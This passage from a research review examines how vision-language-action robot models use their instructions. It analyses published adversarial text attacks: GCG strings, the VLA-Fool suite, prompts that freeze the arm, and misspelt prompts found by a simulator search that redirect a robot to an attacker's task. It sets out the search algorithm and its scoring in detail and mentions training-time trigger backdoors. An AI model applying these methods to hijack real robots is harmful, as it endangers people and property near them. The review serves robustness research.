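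Other teams found the same contrast between suites. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) removed the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with an unrelated sentence. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot still completed the task. With normal instructions, these models succeed in roughly 85 to 100% of runs.

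| Model | Study and replacement text | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Xie and Alanwar, gibberish or empty | 61–64 | 97–100 | 10–13 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fang and colleagues, empty | 83 | 98 | 10 | 85 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Grant and colleagues, empty | 58 | 96 | 12 | – |
| π0 | Fang and colleagues, empty | 28 | 27 | 3 | 16 |
| π0.5 | Xie and Alanwar, gibberish or empty | 76–79 | 62–72 | 7–12 | – |
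| π0.5 | Fang and colleagues, empty | 68 | 57 | 10 | 72 |
| π0.5 | Grant and colleagues, empty | 55 | 32 | 6 | 57 |
| π0.5 | Jiang and colleagues, unrelated sentence | 66 | 65 | 12 | 79 |
| GR00T 1.7 | Jiang and colleagues, unrelated sentence | 53 | 53 | 4 | 60 |

The collapse on Goal is consistent, but the figures for π0.5 on Object range from 32% to 72%. Grant and colleagues started all 50 runs of each task from the same arrangement, which may explain some of the difference. Fei and colleagues reported a significant loss for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, which does not fit the later results.

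How much SmolVLA depends on its prompt varies between trained copies. On Object tasks, the copy adapted to LIBERO succeeded in 89% of runs with the right instruction and in none of 500 runs with a null prompt. Another copy, adapted to the MetaWorld benchmark, completed 85% of the easiest tasks with an instruction and 82% without one. A test on one copy of a model is therefore weak evidence of how far text can steer another.

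### Asking for a different object

Gibberish removes information from the prompt, whereas a request for a different object conflicts with the task the model learned in that scene. Fang and colleagues wrote instructions for 50 alternative tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of runs and the task from its training in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. In one set of scenes, removing the object that the model had learned to pick up raised average success on the requested tasks from 20% to 40%.

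Jiang and colleagues found the same on physical robots in six scenes. They changed the prompt to ask for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 completed the task with the original object in 74% of runs and with the requested one in 6%. For GR00T 1.7, the figures were 91% and 3%.

These success rates can hide some of the text's influence. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed in five Object tasks. When they asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the scene's usual target. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in the training data, whether or not it was there now. The text had redirected these three models' arms, but a success rate would count many of these runs as failures.

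This could explain why π0.5 completed neither task in 42% of Xie and Alanwar's runs. It fits less well with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who saw π0.5 head for the old target in 86.5% of their Object runs. The two teams scored their runs differently and may have used different adapted copies of π0.5, so it remains unclear how readily a plain request can redirect the model.

Negation had no visible effect on π0.5. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the instruction, the robot still completed the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 for the ordinary instruction. The model seems to respond to the words that name the task and not to the meaning of the sentence. Those words seem to work much like the keywords that Rakotonirina and colleagues found in unreadable prompts. An operator therefore shouldn't expect a written "do not" to stop such a robot.

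### Where the text goes inside the model

Text that has no visible effect on the robot still changes the model's internal activity. Grant and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity in each of their five models, and it identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues could likewise identify the requested object from the activity of models that went on to grasp a different one. These results show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to control the robot's movements.

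Activation patching tests whether a model uses its instruction. A researcher runs the model once with the normal instruction and once with an altered one, then copies one layer's internal values from the normal run into the altered run. If the error in the predicted movement changes a lot, that layer carried text information that affects the movement. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) did this for π0.5 and GR00T 1.7 in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, using 10,000 moments from recordings of the Long suite.

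In GR00T 1.7, the text had most of its effect in the early layers of the part that generates movements. In π0.5, the effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Reversing a direction, for example by changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on GR00T 1.7. Naming an object not in the scene had about as little effect as using a synonym. But Wulff and Cangelosi compared single predictions with a recording, so they did not measure whether any of these changes would make a moving robot fail.

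They also estimated the effect of each patch from the gradient, which takes less compute than measuring it directly. GCG uses a similar linear estimate to shortlist tokens. Their estimates closely matched the real effects in GR00T 1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly matched them in π0.5 (0.09). If gradients at the input are equally misleading, GCG would get poor shortlists on π0.5. That is a guess, because they tested gradients inside the movement generator, not at the prompt's tokens.

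Zhang and colleagues traced two routes by which text affects the movements of π0.5, one direct and one through how the model processes the image. In 200 runs with the requested object moved to a new place, the gripper reached it 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64, because that route had been pulling the arm back to the object's old position.

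With objects in their usual places, blocking the direct text pathway made almost no difference, and the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs. The pathway can therefore seem unnecessary even though it can still move the arm. An attacker's string might act through it without naming any object, though Zhang and colleagues did not test such a string.

The text's influence also changes during a task. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) uses gradients to compare how strongly the predicted movement depends on the text and on the image at each step, and reports that the balance shifts markedly from step to step. An average over a whole run can hide the few steps at which the text determines the movement.

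### Why the scene often wins

Robot training data usually come from an operator who repeats one task in one scene. If a cabinet always appears with the instruction "open the cabinet", a model can learn the right movements from the image alone. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model without any text. Across 24 tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, it succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for the same type of model trained with instructions. On the LIBERO benchmark, the model without text succeeded in 99.6% of runs on the Object tasks but only 9.8% on the Goal tasks.

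They explain the result with a bound from information theory. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the movement. The information that instruction and movement share, beyond what the image already provides, has an upper limit:

$$I(a; \ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v),$$

where $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If ten tasks are equally likely in a Goal scene, that uncertainty is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. In an Object scene with only one task it is 0, so the training data give the model no reason to use the text.

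The bound explains why a model can do without the text, but a model may still depend on it. Without an instruction, SmolVLA failed every run in the suite where the text adds no information. Real recordings are also less predictable than LIBERO. On two large real-robot datasets, the model had a training error of 0.13 without text and 0.08 with it. The error without text is about 60% higher, though Lian and colleagues call the two comparable.

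The training data may add to the imbalance. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *LA4VLA* that one recording can hold hundreds or thousands of images, each paired with a movement, but only one instruction. They trained a small model on short motions in stated directions. It moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases when the image matched the instruction, but in only 35% when the image came from the opposite motion.

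Changing the training data gives more direct evidence about the cause. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) trained π0.5 on additional tasks in unchanged layouts, so the model could no longer infer the task from the image alone. Success on the new instructions rose from 0% to 90% with training on a single task, but only from 0% to 28% with training on many. More varied data helps, but it was not enough in this experiment.

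Xie and Alanwar tried the reverse by painting a coloured square on every training image of the Goal suite, with one colour per task, so that the image alone identified the task. The model still obeyed a conflicting instruction in 92% of runs, against 93% for a model trained without squares. The square predicted the task, but that was not enough to make the model rely on it. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the text pathway, already trained in the base model, fitted the data before the model could learn the new cue. If so, what a model relies on depends partly on which cue it learns first.

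Adapting a model to a particular job can further weaken the prompt's influence. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) describes how robot models adapted on small amounts of data can lose the ability to follow new instructions. A factory robot trained for one task might therefore respond less than the public model does to text from either an attacker or its operator.

### Random and optimised gibberish

These experiments used random gibberish, so they do not measure how vulnerable a model is to an unreadable prompt found by a search such as GCG, which can find strings too rare to turn up by chance. If a researcher tries 450 random ten-token strings and none affects the robot, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.7% of all such strings have an effect. But there are about $10^{45}$ such strings, so up to about $7 \times 10^{42}$ of them could still affect the robot. A model would be safe from every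 string only if the text could not influence the robot's movements at all, and the patching and masking experiments found paths from the text to the movements in the models they tested.

Failures under an optimised string are stronger evidence of a successful attack on some suites than on others. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT fails about 90% of the time with an empty string, so the same failure rate under an optimised string would not show that optimisation had any effect. On Object, the same model still succeeds at least 97% of the time when given random gibberish, so frequent failures under an optimised string would be much better evidence that optimisation had an effect.

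It also matters whether the string replaces the instruction or follows it. If the original instruction is still in the prompt, the model has the information it needs, so a failure suggests that the added text interfered. The fair comparison is then the same instruction followed by random gibberish of the same length. For a targeted attack on Goal, the researcher should also check that the model does not perform the attacker's chosen task by default.

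### Could better instruction following help an attacker?

Developers want robots to follow instructions more reliably, and the obvious way is to give the text more influence over the movements. This may also give an attacker's text more influence, but that is an inference, because none of these studies attacks the same model before and after improving how well it follows instructions. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SABER* that the instruction channel makes robot models vulnerable, but they do not make this comparison either.

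The reasoning is easiest to see in the method that Fang and colleagues use to strengthen the text. Their software computes one movement with the instruction, $a_\ell$, and one without it, $a_0$, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_0 + \omega\,(a_\ell - a_0), \qquad \omega > 1.$$

When a separately trained vision-only model supplied $a_0$, this method raised π0.5's success on the alternative tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. The formula applies equally to a user's text and an attacker's. If a string shifts one component of the movement by 0.1 and $\omega$ is 2, the robot receives a shift of 0.2. The effect in a closed loop is less certain, because later images may help the model recover or lead it further off course.

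Watts and Cui (2026) provide some indirect support in *Rephrase Before You Act*. They gave π0.5 needlessly convoluted versions of its instructions. On tasks from its LIBERO training, success fell from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, success was 52% with the standard wording and 48% with the convoluted wording, no measurable change. The model was sensitive to wording mainly where training had taught it to use the text. But this comparison is between tasks rather than between models that follow instructions better or worse, and the rephrasings were not optimised attacks.

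Following prompts better could also make some attacks harder, if the model responds to what a sentence asks for and not to its exact wording. π0.5 turned on a stove in every run when asked to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of runs when asked to "switch on the hot plate", which looks more like memorising a phrase than understanding a request. Training on varied phrasings should reduce that weakness, but has not removed it so far. A copy of π0 trained on rephrased instructions did better on naturally worded requests, yet a single edit could still change its success rate by up to 61 percentage points.

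## How often do unreadable prompts make robot models fail or obey an attacker?

Two teams have tried GCG on OpenVLA in LIBERO, and both report scores of about 79%, but for different outcomes. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, counted runs in which the robot failed at its task, while Li and colleagues, who re-ran the 2025 attack by Jones and others, counted runs in which the arm never moved.

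### Task failures on OpenVLA

Yan and colleagues tested VLA-Fool, their collection of attacks, on a copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, with five trials per task and up to 200 control steps per trial. They used an untargeted GCG search to look for text that would push the model's output as far as possible from the correct movement. With the resulting prompts, the robot failed in 79.23% of runs, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

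Four other versions of the search used only sensible wording. At each step, the program picked the token with the largest gradient and replaced it with a plausible word of the same part of speech. The first version made references vague ("the item" for a named object), and the second changed colours, sizes or materials. The third made spatial terms and quantifiers less precise ("near" for "between"), and the fourth added a negation or a comparison.

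The team also appended what they call random code to the correct instruction, without any search. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Change to the instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, any tokens | 73.81 | 80.00 | 88.10 | 75.00 | 79.23 |
| Search, vague references | 50.00 | 83.33 | 88.10 | 75.00 | 74.11 |
| Search, changed attributes | 33.33 | 83.33 | 54.76 | 54.17 | 56.40 |
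| Search, negation or comparison | 36.71 | 46.67 | 45.24 | 75.00 | 52.32 |
| Search, looser spatial terms | 40.48 | 43.33 | 36.71 | 50.00 | 39.88 |
| Random code, no search | 69.05 | 76.67 | 100 | 83.33 | 82.26 |

(The averages for negation and for spatial terms are as published. The suite figures give 50.9% and 42.6%.)

The random code did about 3 percentage points better than GCG. That gap could easily be chance, because with about 200 runs per attack, the difference between two rates near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that GCG's search worked better than text anyone could type. The paper's example of the random code also contains the words "ignore all", so it was not pure gibberish. Yan and colleagues think that such strings disrupt the model's tokenizer and embeddings, but they did not test this.

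Some failures under the sensible wordings may occur because the robot correctly follows a changed instruction, such as when the search replaces "red" with "blue" or puts "not" before the name of a drawer. In the team's example of negation, however, the robot moved at random and found no drawer.

The failure rate also can't show whether the robot obeyed the attacker. One attack began the prompt with an order to act as an antagonist and overturn the table, followed by the original instruction, and the robot failed in 40.54% of runs. That figure counts every kind of failure, so it doesn't show whether the robot ever tried to overturn the table.

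### Failures that would have happened anyway

VLA-Fool's results include no runs with the original instruction, so the ordinary failure rate must be estimated from other studies. Puthumanaillam and colleagues measured 76.5% success for OpenVLA on LIBERO without an attack, and *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports 68.75%, which means 23.5% to 31.25% of ordinary runs fail. Subtracting these rates from the 79.23% failure rate under GCG leaves an increase of about 48 to 56 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

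This matters most on the Long suite, where OpenVLA fails 46 to 51% of ordinary runs. The 50% failure rate with looser spatial terms could therefore mean that the attack had no effect.

However, Yan and colleagues may already have excluded the runs that fail even with the original instruction. Ten tasks with five trials each make 50 runs per suite, so every rate should be a multiple of 2%, but one is 73.81%. Nearly all the text results fit totals of 42 runs on Spatial, 30 on Object, 42 on Goal and 24 on Long, which could be the runs that succeeded with the original instruction. That would mean success rates of 84% on Spatial and 48% on Long, close to OpenVLA's usual results, although the 60% on Object would be low. If this guess is right, the altered text accounts for nearly all of the 79.23%. But the paper defines the failure rate as one minus the success rate and doesn't describe selecting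 runs this way.

The 200-step limit is also puzzling. When Wu and colleagues tested six other models, an undisturbed Long run took 355 steps on average. A limit of 200 should therefore have cut many runs short, yet half of the Long runs succeeded with looser spatial terms. Neither question affects the comparison between GCG and random code, because both attacks faced the same tasks and limit.

### An arm that never moves

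Li and colleagues scored the Jones attack, which they call RoboGCG, by the share of trials in which the arm stayed still throughout. That share was 79.05% on OpenVLA, 6.92% on SpatialVLA and 0.00% on π0-FAST. On OpenVLA, it ranged from 69.27% on the Long suite to 83.93% on Goal. On SpatialVLA, it did not exceed 10% on any suite.

This is better evidence of a specific effect than VLA-Fool's failure rate. A robot that fails in the ordinary way usually moves towards something and misses it, so ordinary failures should add little to a count of motionless arms. However, the evidence lacks a comparison with random gibberish. Such gibberish probably rarely freezes the arm, since OpenVLA-OFT tends to carry out a default task when its instruction is meaningless, but OpenVLA itself could behave differently.

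The same strict criterion makes the low scores hard to interpret. A string that made the arm swing about and knock over the bowl would count as a failed attack. Li and colleagues report no task success rates for RoboGCG, so the robot could have done its job every time or never done it when π0-FAST scored 0%, and the score shouldn't be read as a measure of safety.

Holding still may also be the easiest behaviour to sustain in a closed loop. If the arm doesn't move and nobody disturbs the table, each camera image is almost the same as the last, so a string that works on the first image is used under nearly the same conditions at every later step. A sustained motion keeps changing the camera's view, so the 79% on OpenVLA is a poor guide to how often a string could produce one.

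### Why the attack worked on only one model

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models encode movements, and they consider OpenVLA's plain bins easier to attack, but they didn't test this. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model, each with a different output format, and run the same search on both.

SpatialVLA's low score also doesn't fit the idea well, since it uses bins too. But it arranges them in an adaptive grid and adds 3D position information to the image, and either difference could explain the score.

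Li and colleagues' other experiments rule out the explanation that π0-FAST cannot be made to hold still. FreezeVLA, an attack that alters the camera image, froze π0-FAST in 59.80% of trials, SpatialVLA in 73.32% and OpenVLA in 95.40%. A trigger word planted during training could also freeze π0-FAST, so its output format doesn't prevent text from stopping the arm.

The search method made a large difference. Projected gradient descent, a simpler way to alter the image, froze π0-FAST in 2.45% of trials, compared with 59.80% for FreezeVLA, although both attacks had the same goal and worked through the same camera. A score of zero for one text search is therefore weak evidence that no text would work, especially since Li and colleagues used each attack's published configuration and Jones and others had developed their attack on OpenVLA.

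Puthumanaillam and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that π0-FAST resists text attacks. They redirected it to a different task in 95.6% of the cases they attacked, using near-normal prompts found by testing candidates in the simulator. Their search compared the decoded movements, so it could favor candidates that came closer to the intended motion. GCG's loss on π0-FAST doesn't measure that progress, so a poor search signal is the most plausible explanation for GCG's zero result, though this is untested.

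A fairly small experiment could narrow down why π0-FAST and SpatialVLA scored low. It would first test whether GCG can find a string that makes π0-FAST output a motionless command for a single fixed image. If it can't, the search is failing. If it can, but the arm still moves during a full run, the string works on one image but not on others. The same test on SpatialVLA would show whether the two low scores have the same cause.

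### An ordinary sentence can stop the robot from succeeding

A small change to a prompt can make a robot model fail. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested whether robot models react to harmful intentions by adding reasons to kitchen tasks from the Goal suite. In one version, a woman wants the stove ready for dinner, and in another, the speaker wants to burn a cat's paws. The wording of the task itself stayed the same.

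OpenVLA-OFT failed all 560 runs in which the instruction came with a reason, but succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with the bare instruction. The 560 runs covered four tasks, seven reasons for each task, four versions of each reason (one harmless and three increasingly explicit about the harm) and five starting layouts. The model also failed all 140 runs with harmless reasons, so its failures on the harmful requests don't show that it refused them.

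Length alone doesn't explain the failures. In Karne and Balaji's tests, the model succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with 20 filler words appended, and in all 40 runs with a short harmless phrase such as "for dinner tonight". But in a smaller check on two tasks, adding a harmless reason of 12 to 14 words made it fail, whether the reason came before or after the instruction. The prompts were well within the model's length limit, and the intended text reached the model, according to the logs. Karne and Balaji attribute the failures to training, where the model never saw a reason because LIBERO pairs each task with one fixed instruction.

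The content of the reason hardly mattered. For a given task and starting layout, the robot's movements differed by at most 0.042 from one reason to another. No run completed any of the tasks that the simulator checks for, even though the prompts contained a complete, correct instruction inside a longer sentence. This was worse than the result Xie and Alanwar got by replacing the whole instruction with gibberish, since their robot still carried out its default task.

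This makes a failure rate of 79% under GCG look less impressive, although the comparison is between OpenVLA and its retrained successor. It also shows that random gibberish of the same length is not enough of a control for text added to an instruction. If Karne and Balaji had used only their filler words as a control, any failure with a longer string might have looked like the result of an attack. An experiment should also include ordinary sentences that the model never saw in training. If those cause as many failures as the string found by the search, the search has added nothing to the failure rate, even if its string causes more failures than gibberish.

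The 560 failures do not show whether an unreadable prompt can produce a movement chosen by the attacker. An unfamiliar sentence can easily make a model fail its original task, but it is unlikely to produce the chosen movement by chance, so success in a targeted attack is much stronger evidence of optimisation than failure at the original task.

### Movements and whole tasks

Attackers have used unreadable prompts to gain some control over OpenVLA. The Jones attack made it sustain low-level movements, and Li and colleagues made robot arms stay still. But completing a task takes much more than repeating one movement. To put a bowl on a plate, the robot has to reach for the bowl, grasp it, lift it, carry it to the plate and let go at the right place, and each stage requires a different movement.

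None of these experiments shows an unreadable prompt doing that. Li and colleagues reviewed the attacks available in 2025 and concluded that they mostly caused unspecific failures or motionless arms. To get longer sequences, they then tampered with the training data, reasoning that this can teach a model behaviour it didn't have before. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't show that an untampered model is safe from such control. A string could in principle make the model carry out another task that it already knows.

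Near-normal text prompts can make a robot model carry out an attacker's task. On the Goal suite, Puthumanaillam and colleagues' full search redirected π0.5 to the attacker's task in 95.1% of cases, while random edits under the same rules did so in 11.7%, so most of the effect came from the search. VLA-Fool's GCG result lacks this kind of control. Puthumanaillam and colleagues required the prompt to remain readable. A search without that requirement would have more strings to choose from but might not find a better one, and none of these studies tried it.

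### Carrying a prompt to another model

An attacker who finds a string on a downloaded public model will usually want to use it on someone else's robot. Yan and colleagues report that Jones and others extended their attack by optimising prompts on one model and using them on others, but give no success rate. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how well a string works on other models. The VLA-Fool team searched for strings on the same fine-tuned copy that it then attacked. It is therefore unknown how often a string found on the public weights would work on a company's private copy.

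An unreadable prompt optimised for one robot model may not work on another. Tokenizers differ between model families, so the same characters can become a different sequence of tokens. Karne and Balaji trace OpenVLA-OFT back to Llama 2 and π0.5 to Gemma, two language models that split text differently. A GCG string consists of tokens chosen for their exact embeddings, so it may lose its effect when the split changes. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share a tokenizer, but OpenVLA-OFT was retrained and doesn't use action bins, so a string optimised to produce a certain bin has no equivalent target in it.

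A private copy that keeps the public model's tokenizer, output format and frozen language model should be the easiest to attack. Retraining the part that generates movements could still change what a given string does.

Failures also do not necessarily carry over from one model to another. Text that completely disabled OpenVLA-OFT had almost no effect on π0.5, which completed its task in 97.1% of runs with Karne and Balaji's harmless reasons and in at least 95.4% with the harmful ones.

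Readable attacks have transferred better between models. Wu and colleagues used only the results of simulated runs to train a small language model to edit instructions so that π0.5 would fail. They tested it on twelve tasks left out of its training, with five runs per task on each of six robot models. Average success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. It fell by 16.7 percentage points on π0.5 and by 15.0 to 26.7 points on the other five models, so the attack was about as effective on models it had not been trained against.

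However, the attacker carried over a way of editing rather than a fixed string, so it had to write new edits for the new tasks. GPT-5 mini, given the same editing tools but no training, lowered success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from weaknesses that any competent language model can exploit with plain text. The drop was largest in the Goal suite, averaging 48.9 points, compared with 8.9 each on Spatial and Object, which is consistent with how much each suite depends on the text.

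Altered images that attack OpenVLA can also work against its retrained version, OpenVLA-OFT. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), patches optimised on OpenVLA with earlier methods left OpenVLA-OFT with average success rates between 41.25% and 69.25%, and a patch designed to transfer disabled it almost completely. But these patches reach the model through the camera, so the results don't show that an unreadable prompt would transfer as well.

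### Tests on physical arms

None of these teams ran an unreadable prompt on a physical robot. The attacks from VLA-Fool and from Wu and colleagues ran only in simulation. Li and colleagues used a physical Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST to test an image patch and attacks planted during training, but not RoboGCG. RoboGCG had scored 0% on that model in simulation, so a physical test would probably have shown little.

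Failure rates on real hardware are hard to interpret, as in their patch experiment, where the robot failed in 42.5% of runs with the printed patch in view. A tampered copy of the same model, on the same arm, failed in about 40% of runs even without its trigger. The untampered model may have been more reliable than that copy, but without knowing how often it failed with no patch in view, we can't attribute the 42.5% to the patch.

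Puthumanaillam and colleagues used near-normal text prompts to attack a physical robot, a small tabletop arm called the SO-100. They searched for the prompts on the robot itself, while a person reset the objects between runs and stood ready to stop the arm. The experiment shows that optimised text can redirect a real robot, but it doesn't test the attack that open weights make possible, in which an attacker finds a string on a downloaded model and uses it on a robot they have never had access to.

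## Can a prompt that looks almost normal redirect a robot?

A misspelling in one word can make a robot model carry out a different task from the one its prompt names. Puthumanaillam and colleagues reported this in June 2026 for nine models in LIBERO and for three on a physical arm. In their main example, the prompt tells the robot to put the bowl on the stove, with one extra letter in "stove", and the robot puts the bowl on the plate. A reader would probably take the extra letter for a typo. The evidence is strongest in scenes where the text alone determines the task. In other scenes, the results conflict with other teams' findings.

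### What counts as a redirection

The attacker chooses one prompt before the run and can't change the model, the camera or the objects. The attack succeeds only if the run ends in the attacker's chosen state, the original task has failed, and the prompt passes four checks:

- It differs from the original by at most 12 inserted, deleted or replaced characters.
- It reads like a command, with no junk words or invisible characters.
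- It doesn't name the attacker's target, even by a synonym, and contains no correction such as "instead" or "ignore".
- It still asks for the original task.

For the last check, a program corrects the prompt's spelling and compares its verb, object, relation and destination with the original's. It also tests whether the original is clearly the closest match among the commands available in the scene, and uses a language model to check whether the two prompts mean the same thing. The prompt must pass all three tests.

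These rules exclude the trivial attack of asking for the other task. However, only software checked whether the prompts looked normal during the search, and language models can be lenient judges of meaning. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the researchers found that 78 of 240 reworded robot instructions changed the task, although a language model had approved all of them. Small misspellings leave less room for such errors than free rewording does, and comparing verbs and objects reduces it further.

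### A search that runs the robot

The search uses the model itself as a reference. For a given camera image, a program computes the movement $A_b$ that the model makes with the original prompt, the movement $A_t$ that it makes when asked plainly for the attacker's task, and the movement $A_\tau$ that it makes with a candidate prompt. It then calculates how far the candidate's movement is from each of the others:

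$$d_t = \frac{\lVert A_\tau - A_t \rVert^2}{\lVert A_b - A_t \rVert^2}, \qquad d_b = \frac{\lVert A_\tau - A_b \rVert^2}{\lVert A_b - A_t \rVert^2}.$$

The main part of the candidate's score is $\max(0,\; d_t - d_b + 0.05)$, and lower is better. Suppose the original movement is 0 and the attacker's is 1 along a single axis. A candidate that produces 0.1 has a squared distance of $d_t = 0.81$ from the attacker's movement and $d_b = 0.01$ from the original, so its score is 0.85. A candidate that produces 0.8 has $d_t = 0.04$ and $d_b = 0.64$, so its score is 0. The plain request for the attacker's task is only a reference and never appears in the attack prompt.

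The whole search works as follows:

1. The program runs the robot with the original prompt and with the plain request, checks that both tasks succeed, and saves the images.
2. It generates variants of the original prompt, such as typing errors, stray spaces, lookalike characters and short harmless endings, and discards those that fail the text checks.
3. It scores the remaining variants on the saved images and runs the most promising ones in the simulator.
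4. If none succeeds, it adds the images from those runs to the saved set and returns to step 2, starting from the best variants so far.
5. When a variant succeeds, the program undoes as many of its edits as it can without losing the effect.

The attacker can use gradients to help choose which letters to change, but the search works without them. The attacker still needs to run the model many times, in a simulator or on a robot.

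### Why scores on saved images mislead

A prompt that works moves the arm to places that the saved images don't show. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use a bound to explain why this matters. Let $\delta_k$ be the distance, at step $k$, between the state of the attacked robot and the state in a reference run that reaches the attacker's target. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the difference between the movement that the attack prompt produces and the one that the reference controller would choose. Both movements are for the state that the attacked robot has actually reached. Then

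$$\delta_{k+1} \le \alpha\,\delta_k + L_u\,\epsilon_k,$$

where $L_u$ limits how much a difference in movement can change the next state, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which an existing deviation can grow in one step. Both runs start from the same state, so $\delta_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $K$ times gives

$$\delta_K \le L_u\left(\epsilon_{K-1} + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \dots + \alpha^{K-1}\,\epsilon_0\right).$$

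With $L_u = 1$, $\alpha = 1.1$ and an error of 0.01 at each of ten steps, the final deviation is at most

$$0.01 \times \frac{1.1^{10} - 1}{1.1 - 1} \approx 0.16.$$

The first error counts 2.36 times as much as the last, because it has nine more steps to grow. If deviations didn't grow ($\alpha = 1$), the limit would be 0.10.

A small deviation helps the attacker because the reference run ends at the attacker's target. If the bowl can be up to 0.2 from its reference position and still count as on the plate, a limit of 0.16 guarantees that it ends up on the plate. But the formula uses the errors at the states the attack prompt itself produces. A candidate prompt can match the attacker's movements almost perfectly on saved images and still have large errors once the arm has moved somewhere else.

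The bound doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. It holds only if small changes in movement have proportionally small effects, which may not be true when the gripper touches an object. The team also didn't measure $\alpha$ or $L_u$ on any robot. If deviations grow, the bound becomes useless over long runs. With the same numbers and 100 steps, it is about 1,400.

Experiments with π0.5 on the Goal suite give more direct evidence that images from the candidates' own runs improve the search. The full search succeeded in 95.1% of cases, compared with 79.3% when it didn't add those images to its saved set and 54.8% when it used a fixed set of observations. Comparing candidates with both reference movements also helped, as success was 71.6% when the program used only the attacker's movement.

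The reported number of queries the search needs is harder to believe. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give an average of about 42 model queries per successful attack, which they define to include the two runs that check whether both tasks are feasible. An ordinary Goal run of π0.5 took about 105 steps in tests by Wu and colleagues. At five steps per query, two such runs would use all 42 queries before the search tested any candidates. The figures may still be useful for comparing versions of the search, since the version with fixed observations needed 239 queries and random edits needed 1,846.

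### Results on nine models

The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites. The first two numeric columns show how often each model completed the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly.

| Model | Original task (%) | Attacker's task, asked plainly (%) | Attack success (%) | Characters edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 2.6 |
| GR00T | 93.9 | 92.6 | 96.8 | 2.5 |
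| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 82.9 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8 | 85.4 | 94.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 94.8 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6 | 82.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 69.4 | 91.8 | 3.7 |
| Octo | 75.1 | 70.8 | 88.6 | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 5.4 |

The number of edited characters averages 3.4 across the models. (The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of whole numbers can't be 3.7, so they are probably means.)

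The attack success rates cover only episodes in which the model could complete both tasks when asked plainly. This is a sensible way to isolate the prompt's effect, but it makes redirection look more common than it would be across all episodes. The suite results imply that the attack redirected OpenVLA in 43% to 64% of all episodes, depending on how often both tasks were feasible in the same episode. For π0.5, the range is 84% to 89%.

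The simulated results also don't show how reliable each prompt is, because the team tested each one with a single run, from the same starting state the search had used to find it. For models that use random noise, the noise was fixed too. A rate of 97.5% therefore means the search found a working prompt for nearly every starting state. A prompt that worked might fail if the bowl started a few centimetres away.

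The results on the Object suite are difficult to reconcile with experiments on whether models use their prompts. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 97.2% of Object episodes when the prompt plainly requested it, and that edited prompts redirected it in 95.0% of the feasible ones. But OpenVLA-OFT almost never switched tasks on a plain request in the experiments by Fang and colleagues, or on Object in those by Xie and Alanwar. It's hard to see how changing a few letters could redirect a model that so rarely follows a plain request. A different choice of target tasks might explain some of the gap. Until the gap is explained, the Goal results deserve the most weight, because several teams have found that the prompt does determine the task in that suite. The attack succeeded there in 83.1% to 97.9% of feasible episodes.

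### The misspelt destination

Puthumanaillam and colleagues used activation patching on π0.5 to find out which part of the prompt caused the redirection. They copied internal values from a run with the original prompt into a run with the attack prompt. In their example, the misspelt destination splits into several tokens. Restoring the original values at those tokens removed the movement towards the attacker's target, while restoring them at "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

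This check is useful, but its result isn't surprising, since the edit was in the destination word. It also doesn't explain why a misspelled "stove" sends the bowl to the plate and not somewhere else. The model may have learned to associate each familiar phrase with a task, so that a misspelled phrase can end up closer to the wrong task. The search would then only have to find a misspelling that ends up close to the attacker's task. This would also explain why random edits so rarely worked.

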